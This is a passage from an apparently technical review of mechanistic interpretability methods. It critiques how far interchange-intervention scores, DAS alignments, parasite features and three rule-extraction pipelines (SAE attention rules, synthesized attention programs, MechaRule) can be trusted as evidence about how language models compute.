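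The model might instead use different rules for different sentences, following the subject in short ones and the nearest noun in long ones. Both rules would then get middling scores, much as a single rule would if it held loosely for all sentences. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to report IIA separately for each type of sentence and include enough sentences in which the rules disagree.

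## Checking whether a high match score can be trusted

A network can have a high IIA for a rule but compute its answer another way. DAS searches hundreds or thousands of dimensions for directions that produce the predicted outputs, and some directions can do this without encoding the variable in the rule.

### Dormant directions

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that can arise when researchers patch a learned direction instead of a whole activation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain it in *Parasite Features* as a combination of two perpendicular directions. Activations differ along the first between the inputs, but later layers don't use it. The second can change the output but is dormant, meaning it does not distinguish normal inputs. A patch along a direction between the two turns the difference along the first into a change along the second.

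Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is −1 after a singular subject and +1 after a plural one, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 after every normal sentence, but the model would choose "are" if it rose to 1. The model gets the subject's number from elsewhere. The base has a singular subject and the activation (−1, 0), and the source has a plural subject and the activation (1, 0). If we replace only the base's component along the diagonal between the two coordinates with the source's, we get (0, 1), and the model switches to "are" as the rule predicts. But if we replace the whole activation with the source's, we get (1, 0) and the verb doesn't change.

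Researchers should therefore compare patching a learned direction with patching the whole activation. If only the direction patch changes the verb, its result can't be trusted. The comparison can miss the illusion when the activation also contains the variable the model really uses, because then both patches change the verb.

According to Sutter and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues consider these patches unfaithful because they use the null space, the set of directions that have no effect on later layers. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that a genuine variable may also lie partly in the null space. For example, the output of the tiny network for "p and q" in the previous section depends only on h₁ + h₂, so the direction (1, −1) is in the null space. The direction for p, (0.94, 0.34), is not perpendicular to (1, −1), so part of it lies in the null space.

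We can't just remove the part of the direction that the output ignores, because it keeps p separate from q. For example, if the base has p = 0, q = 1 and the source has p = 1, q = 0, taking only p from the source should give "true". Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) gives an output of 0.08, which is "true". Swapping along (1, 1), the only direction the output uses, gives −0.52, which is "false", because it also brings in the source's q.

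The reply is therefore right that using the null space is not a sign of failure. The two examples differ, though, because h₁ + h₂ in the "p and q" network varies with p on every normal run, whereas the second coordinate in the agreement example stays constant unless somebody patches it. Researchers can check for this difference by comparing the values after a swap with those in normal runs. Sutter and colleagues cite Grant and colleagues (2025), who make a similar distinction between harmless departures from normal activations, which stay in the null space, and pernicious ones, which switch on pathways that the model does not normally use.

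### Maps that can fit any rule

DAS learns a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map that can be inverted. In an earlier study, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without further restrictions some map will match any rule system to any network perfectly. The theorem covers interchange interventions, in which every replacement value comes from an actual input. It has five assumptions:

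1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to place the variables of the rule in the order in which the rule computes them.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost always holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but they cite evidence that real language models can produce nearly every word in their vocabulary.

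Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each input produces a distinct activation, so the combined coordinates after a swap still identify the base and source inputs. The inverse map can then send that combination to an activation that makes the network give the answer the rule predicts, so the map does the computation and the network only reads out the result.

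The experiments also covered networks that can't do the task, which the theorem doesn't. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their rule has one inner variable, which records whether the names follow the order ABAB or ABBA. The rule outputs B in the first case and A in the second. They used a reversible neural network as the map and intervened in the middle layer of Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learned the task, yet the map reached an IIA of 100% on randomly weighted models of every size.

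They then followed the largest model through training. It began to get the answers right at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer map had almost perfect IIA at every checkpoint. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Rotations came close to perfect IIA only when training was complete, and their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

A map that works like a lookup table should fail on inputs it has not seen. IIA was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so testing with new names would have exposed the problem with this result. Sutter and colleagues describe the theorem as equivalent to a kind of overfitting. But the maps did generalise to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set isn't enough to detect the problem.

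The theorem doesn't apply when the map is restricted to rotations. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so it can't rearrange activations into a lookup table. It can isolate a variable only if the network already encodes that variable in its own set of directions. Researchers who use DAS therefore assume that the network encodes its variables this way, which is known as the linear representation hypothesis. Those who swap individual neurons make the stronger assumption that each variable has its own neurons.

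The assumption could be false. For example, a coordinate could be +1 for plural subjects in the present tense and singular subjects in the past tense, and −1 otherwise. The model can compute the subject's number from this coordinate and the tense, but no single direction isolates number. A low IIA with rotations could then mean that the rule is wrong or that the network encodes the variable in a way that rotations can't isolate. We could use a more flexible map to find out which, but a high score may then reflect only the map. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

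The type of map used can change what a researcher concludes. In a three-layer network that compares two pairs of objects, rotations found the two equalities in the early layers but did much worse in the third, so a researcher might conclude that the network no longer keeps them there in a usable form. With non-linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was almost perfect in all three layers. We can't tell from the scores alone which description is right.

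But in practice, flexible maps don't fit every rule. A rule whose only inner variable was the identity of the first object stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their map, because the network does seem to encode the first object. They recommend choosing the kind of map case by case. Intuitively, the close match between rotation scores and task accuracy suggests linear encoding, but they admit that they can't justify this formally.

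### Parasite features

Linear maps can also produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* describes a kind of match that links two directions with unrelated functions. A discriminative direction separates the inputs into two groups, such as masculine and feminine subjects. Moving the activation along a steering direction changes the output, for instance from a singular verb to a plural one. A map has found a parasite feature if it uses the discriminative direction to move the activation along the steering direction, even though the two are causally independent in the model.

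In an invented example, an activation codes gender as −3 for masculine and +3 for feminine, and number as −1 for singular and +1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" has the activation (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" has (3, −1). We swap along the direction at 45 degrees to both coordinates:

v = (1, 1) / √2

difference between source and base = (6, 0)

part of the difference along v = (3, 3)

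activation after the swap = (−3, −1) + (3, 3) = (0, 2)

The swap has changed Number from −1 to +2, so the model now predicts "are", even though both subjects are singular. If our rule had been the absurd "use a plural verb after feminine subjects", this swap would count as a success.

The trick works here because gender has a larger range than number. If gender were −1 or +1, the swap would add only (1, 1) and leave number at 0, between singular and plural. A more general linear map removes this limitation. When we swap a single coordinate, every linear map changes the activation in the same form:

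h̃ = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w

Here h_b and h_s are the base and source activations, and the map reads the difference between them along direction r and writes the change along direction w. A rotation requires r and w to be the same, but in a general linear map they can differ as long as r · w = 1. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1.5), a gender difference of 2 moves number by 3, from −1 to +2.

Sutter and colleagues proved that such a map exists whenever a discriminative and a steering direction exist, don't coincide, and satisfy

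g / s > (m + t) / 2d

where s is how far inputs of the same group spread along the discriminative direction, and d is the distance that both groups keep from its midpoint. Along the steering direction, t is the threshold at which the output changes, g is the smallest gap between any activation and a threshold, and m is the largest value that any activation reaches. Tight, well-separated groups make the condition easy to meet. Rotations need stricter conditions, including d > m + t, but they aren't immune.

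Sutter and colleagues used rotations followed by a linear map that can stretch just two of the rotated coordinates. They trained this combination on 400 pairs of sentences to make the gender of the subject control the number of the verb in Pythia-1B, then tested it on 50 other pairs. It had strong effects in many layers, while rotations alone had weaker effects. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best log-odds score was 2.83 with stretching and 2.03 without it, which means the intended verb number became about 17 and 8 times as likely relative to the other. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone did slightly better than rotations with stretching, with a best score of 2.53. Ordinary DAS may therefore find parasites in some models, though Sutter and colleagues do not settle the cause.

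This parasite is easy to dismiss because nobody would propose that English verbs agree with the gender of the subject. Their second task is more worrying because its rule is plausible. A model adding 27 and 64 might compute the units and the tens separately, along with a variable for whether to carry a 1. If we replace that variable's value with the one from "The sum of 18 and 11 is", where there is no carry, the rule predicts that the model will answer 81 instead of 91. Mueller and colleagues included this variable in their benchmark, where rotations failed to find it in Llama 3.1 8B. The stretched map succeeded at layer 20.

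Sutter and colleagues then trained new maps to make the carry add or subtract each number from 1 to 9, instead of 10. No sensible method of addition has a carry worth 7, but every map worked at least 96.6% of the time. The high score for 10 is therefore no evidence that the model uses the carry as the rule describes.

They also moved prompts to many points in the two-dimensional space the map had found and recorded how the answer changed. Prompts with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, but the answers changed along the other. In ordinary subject-verb agreement, by contrast, singular prompts lay in the region where the model predicts singular verbs, and plural prompts lay in the region where it predicts plural verbs. This is a good test because it shows whether the variable's normal values already produce the outputs that the rule assigns to them.

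Removing the two-dimensional space reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Sutter and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the model doesn't need the space, though they note that other components may have compensated. But removing random spaces of the same size left accuracy at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials, so the model may use the space a little. The maps for other values of the carry are better evidence.

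Another weakness of the definition is that it requires the two directions to be causally independent, but Sutter and colleagues offer only conditions that should be sufficient for this, not a general test. For gender and verb number, we can judge independence from what we know about English. A carry and the tens digit are related by the rules of arithmetic, so the argument there depends more on the geometry. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still represent a real carry in some non-linear form.

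A third experiment shows that testing on new vocabulary does not catch every spurious match. Llama 3.1 8B read sentences such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding" and judged whether the sentiment was positive or negative. The map learned to make the topic control the answer, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives absent from training, a swap between topics still made the intended answer about 37 times as likely relative to the other. The topic and sentiment directions were both real and applied to new words, so the test did not reveal that the link between them was spurious.

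### Several rules for one network

Even if a match is not spurious, it may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues (2025) showed that many algorithms can align with the same network. A perfect IIA therefore shows that a rule is compatible with the network under the tested swaps, but we need more evidence to claim that the network follows this rule rather than another.

For agreement, a model might store the noun's number, or store the noun and look up its number later. Both rules predict the same verb form whenever we swap a subspace that holds the noun's identity. More pairs of this kind won't separate the two rules, so researchers need to use the second rotation described earlier to look for the noun's identity inside the subspace.

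Some differences between matching descriptions are harmless. One study may describe a two-dimensional subspace for number by one pair of directions and another study by a different pair, without disagreeing about anything that matters. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, worked out which changes are always safe. They group the coordinates of a representation into blocks, each of which determines one concept. They proved that a change of coordinates preserves every abstraction built on these blocks if, and only if, it consists of two steps:

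1. Transform the coordinates within each block in any way that can be reversed.
2. Move coordinates to new positions, and keep a record of which ones belong to which concept.

Their counterexample mixes two blocks, and we can apply it to agreement. Let x₁ be 1 for plural and 0 for singular, and let x₂ be 1 for past tense and 0 for present. We replace x₁ with y₁ = x₁ XOR x₂ and keep y₂ = x₂. This loses no information, because y₁ XOR y₂ recovers the number. But to make the subject singular, we have to set y₁ equal to y₂, which is 0 in a present-tense sentence and 1 in a past-tense one. No fixed value of y₁ means "singular", so intervening on y₁ alone no longer corresponds to intervening on number.

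Researchers should therefore swap and report whole subspaces and avoid giving meanings to individual directions inside them. If two runs of DAS find different directions, researchers should first check whether those directions span the same subspace. The theorem gives no guarantee for changes that mix blocks, although a particular abstraction may still hold after such a change.

Zaghw and colleagues tested the idea on small networks trained to compress and rebuild artificial data. They trained one reference network and ten others, and kept the four that rebuilt the data accurately. They then edited a concept in the reference network and translated the edit into the corresponding block of each of the other four. The results were close to the correct output, with a normalised error of at most 0.012, compared with about 0.008 for rebuilding the data without an edit. This is an easy case, because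 the design of the networks matched the way the data had been generated. The theorem also starts from blocks and an abstraction already known to be correct, so we can't use it to check whether a DAS run has found a correct abstraction.

### Overfitting in DAS

DAS can overfit even when it learns only one direction. In Pythia-1B, a direction consists of 2,048 numbers, and the agreement experiment in *Parasite Features* had 400 training pairs. With more numbers to adjust than examples, the search can find a direction that works well for the nouns in the training set but poorly for others.

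Kumon and Yanaka compared DAS with plain patching, which involves no training. On their separate vocabulary, the patching maps stayed much the same, but the DAS scores fluctuated considerably. They conclude that DAS may overfit to particular words or sentence patterns, and warn that a direction trained on a single output word may just promote that word. They also argue that earlier DAS studies of grammar did not test the method thoroughly enough on unfamiliar material. For instance, *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* tested transfer between animate and inanimate nouns, but some output words were the same for both.

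The comparison is a good reason to distrust DAS scores from a single vocabulary, but patching is not a substitute for DAS because the two methods test different claims. Patching head 7.5 shows that the head affects the choice between "." and "her", which can hold for new words even if the head carries several kinds of information. DAS is meant to isolate one variable, which is harder to do and easier to get wrong. Still, the DAS alignment for price limits in Alpaca, described earlier, worked about as well on new limits as on the ones used to train it.

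Linguistic theory can supply further restrictions on the map. If embedded questions and clefts involve the same dependency, a single map should work for both, and researchers can train it on one construction and test it on the other. Theory also predicts that some changes should make no difference. In English, replacing "man" with "woman", or "counter" with "counters", should not affect the number of the verb, so researchers can include such pairs in the training data and penalise any map that changes the verb. These restrictions don't depend on whether the network encodes number linearly, so they are useful when researchers have to try a more flexible map.

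Using linguistic theory to shape the map carries a risk, because a network may not divide up language as linguists do. Kumon and Yanaka found no common set of components for the eight polarity constructions, although a classic theory treats them alike. If researchers had forced one map to cover all eight, a low score could have meant either that the model doesn't represent licensing or that it represents it in several ways. A high score is also weaker evidence for a theory that has shaped the map. It seems best to use some of the theory's predictions to train the map and keep others for testing.

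### Middling scores

Many studies end up with an IIA of about 0.7, which is too low to confirm the rule but too high to ignore. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 Small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and got similar scores in most layers. They considered several rules, each with one inner variable. The table shows what some of these rules predict for an invented pair, with 2 + 3 + 4 as the base and 7 + 1 + 5 as the source.

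| Variable taken from the source | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| First number | 7 + 3 + 4 = 14 |
| Sum of the first two | 8 + 4 = 12 |
| Sum of the last two | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Sum of all three | 13 |

Up to layer 4, the rules that keep the three numbers separate had high scores. By layer 11, only the rule for the complete sum still worked. The scores changed gradually in between. The sum of the first two numbers scored higher than the other partial sums, probably because the model can attend to the first number while it processes the second, but not yet to the third.

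The complete sum had a perfect score in every layer, including the early ones, where the model had not added anything yet. DAS could use a 256-dimensional subspace, and copying that much from the source was enough to carry over everything that determines the answer. The perfect score therefore does not show when the addition happens.

Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the middle layers represent different quantities for different inputs. They therefore combine several rules into one whose inner variable depends on the input. Some inputs get no inner variable, so the combined rule does not explain how the network handles them. This creates a trade-off between the share of inputs the rule explains and its IIA on them. On the addition task and a Boolean logic task, combined rules explained more inputs than single rules at every level of IIA.

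Suppose that "agree with the subject" has an IIA of 0.70 on a test set with equal numbers of short and long sentences, with 0.98 on the short ones and 0.42 on the long ones. We can be more informative than the overall 0.70 by reporting the rule for short sentences only and saying that half of the data is unexplained. If "agree with the nearest noun" reaches 0.90 on the long sentences, we can instead report a combined rule that covers the whole test set with an IIA of 0.94.

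If a single rule holds loosely for every input, the failures should fall roughly evenly across inputs. Researchers can check whether the same inputs keep failing when they retrain the map or pair those inputs with different sources. Combining rules also makes overfitting easier. If we assign each input to whichever rule fits it, the score will go up even when none of the rules is right. We should base the assignment on a property we can state in advance, such as sentence length, or learn it on one set of inputs and test it on another.

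### A checklist

These checks apply whenever someone cites a rule's high IIA as evidence that a model follows it. The examples use the rule "agree with the subject".

1. Repeat the search on a model of the same design with random weights, using the same kind of map and the same number of training pairs. If the score is similar, the map is probably doing the work. A low score here doesn't rule out parasite features, because the direction that steers the verb may exist only in the trained model.
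2. Train the map on a wrong rule. Keep the subject's number as the variable but have it control something else, such as the tense of the verb, or let the subject's gender control the verb's number. Arora and colleagues used a related control in *CausalGym*, adapted from Hewitt and Liang's random labels for probes. If the wrong rule scores about as high as the right one, the original score is not evidence for the rule.
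3. Test on new vocabulary. Change the nouns, the words between subject and verb, and the verbs themselves, so that a map trained on "is" and "are" also has to predict "has" and "have".
4. Use the simplest map that works. Start with single neurons or one learned direction, then allow more directions, and try non-linear maps last. Report the score at each stage, because a rule that needs an eight-layer map to fit has much weaker support than one that fits with a single direction.
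5. Score the rival rules on the same pairs, with enough pairs on which they disagree. If "store the number" and "store the noun" both pass, report both.

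## Extracting rules from a trained model

A causal abstraction test starts from a rule, but nobody has a ready theory of what most of GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads do. Three recent pipelines therefore extract rules from the model itself. One pipeline's rules describe when an SAE feature of a head is active, another's describe where a head attends, and the third's describe when changing a single activation changes the model's answer. All three first fit their rules to recorded data, so it matters whether the researchers also intervened on the model to check them.

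### Reading rules off an attention head

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) derived rules for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features from the weights of GPT-2 Small, instead of labelling the features by hand. They used an existing SAE with 24,576 features to describe each attention head's input, and trained a new one with 2,048 features on each head's output. Each rule specifies which input features make a given output feature active.

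Let xᵢ be the vector that enters the head at position i, and let a(t,i) be the attention that position t pays to position i. The head's output at position t is

yₜ = Σᵢ a(t,i) W_V xᵢ

where W_V is the matrix that produces the values. The SAE rewrites xᵢ as a sum of directions dⱼ, each multiplied by fⱼ(xᵢ), the activation of feature j, plus an error that the derivation ignores. If u is the vector that the second SAE uses to read off an output feature, substituting this sum gives

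output activation = σ( Σᵢ Σⱼ a(t,i) × fⱼ(xᵢ) × value-score(j) )

value-score(j) = dⱼᵀ W_Vᵀ u

Here σ turns negative numbers into 0. The attention weights depend on features too:

a(t,i) ∝ exp( Σ_q Σ_k f_q(xₜ) × f_k(xᵢ) × attn-score(q,k) )

attn-score(q,k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

The value score measures how much feature j raises the output feature if the head attends to it. The attention score measures how strongly a feature q at the current position makes the head attend to a feature k at an earlier position. Both depend only on the weights and the SAE directions, so researchers can compute them without running the model on any text.

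Different combinations of the two scores produce three kinds of rule. Friedman and colleagues illustrate them with an output feature that promotes "English" after a Canadian city and the word "speaks", unless the city is Montreal. Suppose that "Vancouver" has an attention score of 1 and a value score of 1, and that "Montreal" has an attention score of 2 and a value score of −0.5. The other words count as one more position with both scores at 0, and every feature has an activation of 1. With these invented numbers, the feature behaves as follows at "speaks":

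| Cities earlier in the text | Attention on "Vancouver" | Attention on "Montreal" | Output activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | 0.73 | none | 0.73 |
| Vancouver, Montreal | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Vancouver twice, Montreal | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The top row shows a skip-gram rule, "Vancouver … speaks → English", with any number of words in between. The middle row shows an absence rule, where the feature is active only if "Montreal" is absent. When "Montreal" is present, it takes most of the attention and pushes the total below zero. The bottom row shows a counting rule, where two mentions of "Vancouver" outweigh one of "Montreal".

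The input features form about 600 million possible pairs, too many to list. For each output feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 key features with the highest value scores, and for each of these, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by a gradient that estimates how much each pair affects the output feature. They then described each output feature as a list of skip-gram rules joined by "or".

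To evaluate the rule lists, Friedman and colleagues sampled 100 features per head and predicted whether each was active at a given position. Recall is the share of active cases that the rules identify, and precision is the share of predicted activations that are correct. About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe a majority of the features well. Choosing pairs by gradient gave higher recall with fewer rules, but lower precision. The paper plots recall and precision averaged over all heads, but for separate layers it plots only F1, which combines the two. F1 is generally lower in higher layers, even though the features there need more rules.

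The test is lenient. Its active examples were those that activated the feature most strongly, and its inactive examples came from random text. For example, one first-layer feature responds to the pattern "If … then", which seldom appears in random text, so an overly broad rule will make few visible mistakes. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this design favours recall. A harder test would use texts that contain the pattern but don't activate the feature.

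Absence rules produce such texts. To find them, Friedman and colleagues took the best skip-gram pair for each feature and looked for a distractor, an input feature that draws more attention than the key and has a negative value score. The abstract gives the share of first-layer features with a distractor as over a fourth, the introduction gives it as over a third, and the results section reports a majority of skip-gram features, with the share rising in higher layers. The majority presumably covers all layers, and the two smaller figures may have different denominators. The criterion is easy to meet, since the value score need only be slightly negative. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to "://", but not if the address contains "twitter". The value score is 0.119 for "://" and only −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" works almost entirely by drawing attention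 away from "://". Distractors are also fairly rare, appearing in 5% to 25% of the texts that contain the skip-gram pattern.

Friedman and colleagues tested the absence rules for first-layer features by putting one to four copies of a distracting word in front of texts that normally activate each feature. The average activation fell with each copy. This supports the rules, but any extra word could take some attention away from the key, because attention weights always sum to one. Adding an unrelated word instead would show how much of the fall is due to the distracting word. They did not change activations inside the model or measure the effect on its next word, so the experiment doesn't show that these features affect what GPT-2 writes.

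The input side of a rule can be stated in words only in the first layer, where each vector corresponds to one token. In higher layers, the rule refers to other SAE features, which still need to be labelled. The output feature has no formal description in any layer, so a rule can specify precisely when feature 94 of a head is active but not what that feature is for.

### Programs that reproduce attention

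Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, avoid SAE features altogether. They had a language model write Python programs that take a sentence and return a full table of attention weights. Their pipeline covers every head in BERT-base, GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, 1,664 in total:

1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record where each head attends.
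2. Put a summary of the strongest attention weights into a prompt of about 4,000 tokens.
3. Ask Claude Sonnet 4 to write a function that reproduces the pattern. It can use spaCy and NLTK, two libraries for analysing grammar.
4. Run the function, compare its output with the real attention, and give it a score of zero if it fails to run.
5. Show Claude the best and worst cases and ask for one revision, then keep whichever version does better on other stories.

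The whole library cost about $150. The score in steps 4 and 5 is intersection over union (IoU), which compares the real attention A with the program's attention Â:

IoU = Σ min(A, Â) / Σ max(A, Â)

Both sums run over all pairs of positions. Suppose one row of the real attention is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the program puts everything on the first token, (1, 0, 0). The smaller values add up to 0.7 and the larger ones to 1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.3, so the row's IoU is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. This is lower than the 70% of attention that the program places correctly, because the misplaced 30% enters the denominator twice, once where the model puts it and once where the program does. An IoU of 0.70 therefore means that the program places about 82% of the attention correctly.

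The best median IoU was 0.70. Hayes and colleagues report means of 0.69 for GPT-2, 0.74 for TinyLlama and 0.79 for Llama-3B in the main text, but their appendix gives 0.61 for GPT-2 and 0.67 for TinyLlama. The fit is much worse for BERT, which attends to later words as well as earlier ones.

These scores come from the best program in the library, which is rarely the one that Claude wrote for the head. A program written for another head fitted better 95.8% of the time in GPT-2 and 99.9% of the time in TinyLlama. When each head is scored with its own program, the means in the appendix are only 0.46 and 0.28. Claude's reading of a particular head is therefore often poor, and much of the success comes from searching a large collection of common patterns. The final programs can still be accurate, but they are closer to a catalogue of attention patterns than to an explanation of each head.

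Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by running the model with some heads' attention weights replaced by the programs' output, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing 25% of the heads (36 in GPT-2 Small) raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and a 16% rise means that the model gives the correct next word about 14% less probability on a geometric average. They call this an interchange intervention, but the replacement comes from a program rather than a source input, and there is no rule to compare the model's output with.

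The significance of the 16% depends on what those heads were doing. Many heads attend mostly to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink, and one interpretation is that a head attends there when it has nothing useful to copy. A program that always attends to the first token will match such a head almost perfectly, and Hayes and colleagues replaced these heads first.

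Their comparison with zero-ablation, which removes the heads' contributions, partly supports this. In GPT-2 and Llama, the programs raised perplexity less than zero-ablation at every level of replacement. In TinyLlama, the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or removed. On six question-answering benchmarks, replacing heads with programs and removing them gave about the same performance, up to roughly half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama. Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method almost completely captures the role of up to 30–40% of heads, because replacing that many didn't hurt benchmark performance. The benchmarks can't support that conclusion for GPT-2 or TinyLlama, since removing the same heads did little harm either. The perplexity results are better evidence, at least for GPT-2 and Llama.

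A further control gave heads a program from the wrong category, such as a syntactic program for a head that attends to the first token. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced. So even a head the model can do without can cause serious damage by attending to the wrong words, presumably because it then copies irrelevant information into the residual stream. This shows that the correctly matched programs get something right, but a program that always picks the first token might do as well for many of these heads. Such a program would also be a fairer baseline than zero-ablation, because zeros are a harsh replacement.

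Even a perfect program would describe only where a head attends. The network would still supply the values the head copies, as well as the MLP blocks. The program also wouldn't show how the model works out where to attend. Suppose a head attends from "counter" to "keys" in our example sentence, and a program reproduces this by using spaCy to find the subject. We then know that the head finds the subject, but not how the model identifies it, because the program relies on spaCy's parser.

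### If-then rules for single activations

Sovrano and colleagues built MechaRule, a pipeline that looks for single activations that change the model's answers when replaced, then learns a rule for when the answers change. They call these activations neurons, but each is one entry in the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream.

Their arithmetic prompts have the form "a + b =", with numbers up to 299 and all four basic operations. Qwen2-7B answered 71.8% correctly, Qwen2-1.5B 55.2% and GPT-J only 2.0%. The pipeline has four stages:

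1. **Find rules for success.** A language model looks at correct and incorrect answers and proposes yes-or-no properties, such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200". A rule learner combines these into if-then rules that predict whether the model will be right.
2. **Reduce the work.** Each rule divides the prompts into those it covers and those it doesn't. The pipeline picks a small, varied sample from both groups and uses EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, to shortlist activations.
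3. **Search by ablation.** It replaces groups of activations with their averages while the model generates its answer, and narrows down to single activations that change many answers.
4. **Learn a rule for each activation.** The rule learner runs again, this time to predict which prompts change when that activation is replaced.

The search in the third stage is a form of group testing, which doctors use to find a few infected people by pooling blood samples. Suppose that one of 1,024 activations matters. Testing them singly takes 1,024 ablations. Ablating all of them together, then each half, then each half of whichever half matters, and so on, takes only 21. MechaRule abandons a group if ablating it changes fewer than 20% of the answers in either sample, using the upper end of a confidence interval rather than the estimate itself to be cautious. It applies the same standard to single activations,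 which lets in some weaker ones. Ablating one of these changed at most 11% of the answers in either sample, but it passed because the upper limit was 21%.

The shortcut works if a group that contains an important activation also has a large effect when ablated together. In layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, ablating one group of 475 activations reduced accuracy on initially correct prompts to 1% or less. One half of the group was responsible for nearly all of this effect, and ablating a single activation in that half reduced accuracy to 3% on the prompts covered by the rule and 0% on the others. The search finds such an activation easily, but if ablating it ruins nearly every answer, whether or not the rule applies, the model may need it to produce any sensible text. Only 9 of the 135 activations located for arithmetic in this model were also located for a second, unrelated task, so most are more specific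 than that. Measuring how much ablating each activation damages ordinary text would show which ones are not.

Averaged over both tasks, the search needed 2.14% as many ablations as testing every activation. It found 66.0% of the activations that exhaustive testing found, and 97.0% of the strongest ones, which change at least half of the answers. The arithmetic results depend heavily on the direction of the change:

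| Change in the answer | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2-1.5B | GPT-J | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct to incorrect | 120 of 160 | 38 of 38 | 298 of 398 | 77% found |
| Incorrect to correct | 11 of 168 | 3 of 23 | 10 of 16 | 12% found |

An obvious explanation is that ablating a group can break an answer if ablating any one member does, but can repair an answer only if no other member causes damage. Ablating a few hundred activations will usually break something, so the search abandons the group. The search therefore uses few ablations partly because it gives up too early. In Qwen2-1.5B, the search for repairs used 0.42% as many ablations as exhaustive testing, but found only 3 of 23 activations.

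The exhaustive tests covered the same shortlist, so they can't reveal activations that the shortlist missed. This matters little for Qwen2-1.5B, where the shortlist's 43,008 entries included every MLP output in the model (28 layers with 1,536 entries each). EAP-IG's ranking within the shortlist would have been a poor guide on its own. In Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 activations it ranked highest were in layer 27 and none were in layers 3 or 4. When Sovrano and colleagues measured the effects by ablation, 42 of the top 50 were in layers 3 and 4.

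They judge the final rules by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if a rule predicts every change correctly and 0 if it does no better than chance. Across both tasks and all three models, 399 of 1,749 located activations got a rule with a correlation of at least 0.70 on held-out prompts. For arithmetic alone the figure is 241 of 485, or about half:

| Model | Activations located | Rules scoring at least 0.70 on held-out prompts | Rules scoring at least 0.70 when fitted to all prompts |
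|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 135 | 114 | 41 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 40 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-J | 310 | 115 | 224 |

GPT-J contributes nearly half of the successful rules even though it can hardly do arithmetic. Its rules for breaking correct answers are therefore based on about 2% of the prompts. For Qwen2-7B, far more rules pass on the held-out data than on the data used to fit them, although rules normally do worse on held-out data. The held-out prompts may be easier to predict, in which case the figure of 114 is too high.

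To test whether the initial rules help, Sovrano and colleagues repeated the search with prompts grouped in other ways. Across both tasks, the search produced 399 successful descriptions with real rules, 342 with clusters based on the model's activations, and 124 with rules learned from shuffled labels. Meaningful groups of prompts clearly help, but deriving them from rules adds comparatively little.

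The choice of replacement matters more. Replacing activations in Qwen2-7B with a real value close to the average, instead of the average for that position, reduced the number of activations with any rule from 135 to 50. Whether most of the 135 have a rule therefore depends on which of two rather similar replacements we use, and the 50 are a better basis for claims about the model.

In Qwen2-7B, every correct answer became wrong under at least one of the 135 single ablations, and 72.8% of wrong answers became right under at least one. The second result doesn't give us a way to improve the model, since we would have to know the right answer to choose among the 135 outputs. A rule that depends only on the prompt could in principle choose the ablation in advance, but the reported coverage doesn't measure how often it would choose correctly.

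MechaRule's rules have better causal support than those of the other two pipelines in one respect, because each rule predicts the outcome of an intervention. But the rules predict when an activation matters, not what it represents. If replacing an activation breaks answers between 175 and 200, the activation might encode that range, or it might help with all answers while the model has a backup for the others. An interchange intervention, which copies in the activation's value from a prompt with a different result, would help distinguish these explanations.

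### What the extracted rules leave unexplained

The three pipelines produce different kinds of description, so their scores aren't comparable:

| | Rules for attention features | Programs for heads | MechaRule (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the rules describe | Which earlier and current features activate an output feature | Which words a head attends to | Which prompts change when one activation is replaced |
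| Coverage | A sample of 100 features from each head of GPT-2 Small | All heads in four models, many of them poorly matched | 485 activations in three models, MLP outputs only |
| Fidelity | Most features fit with about 100 rules, less well in higher layers | Median IoU of up to 0.70 | 241 rules with a correlation of at least 0.70 |
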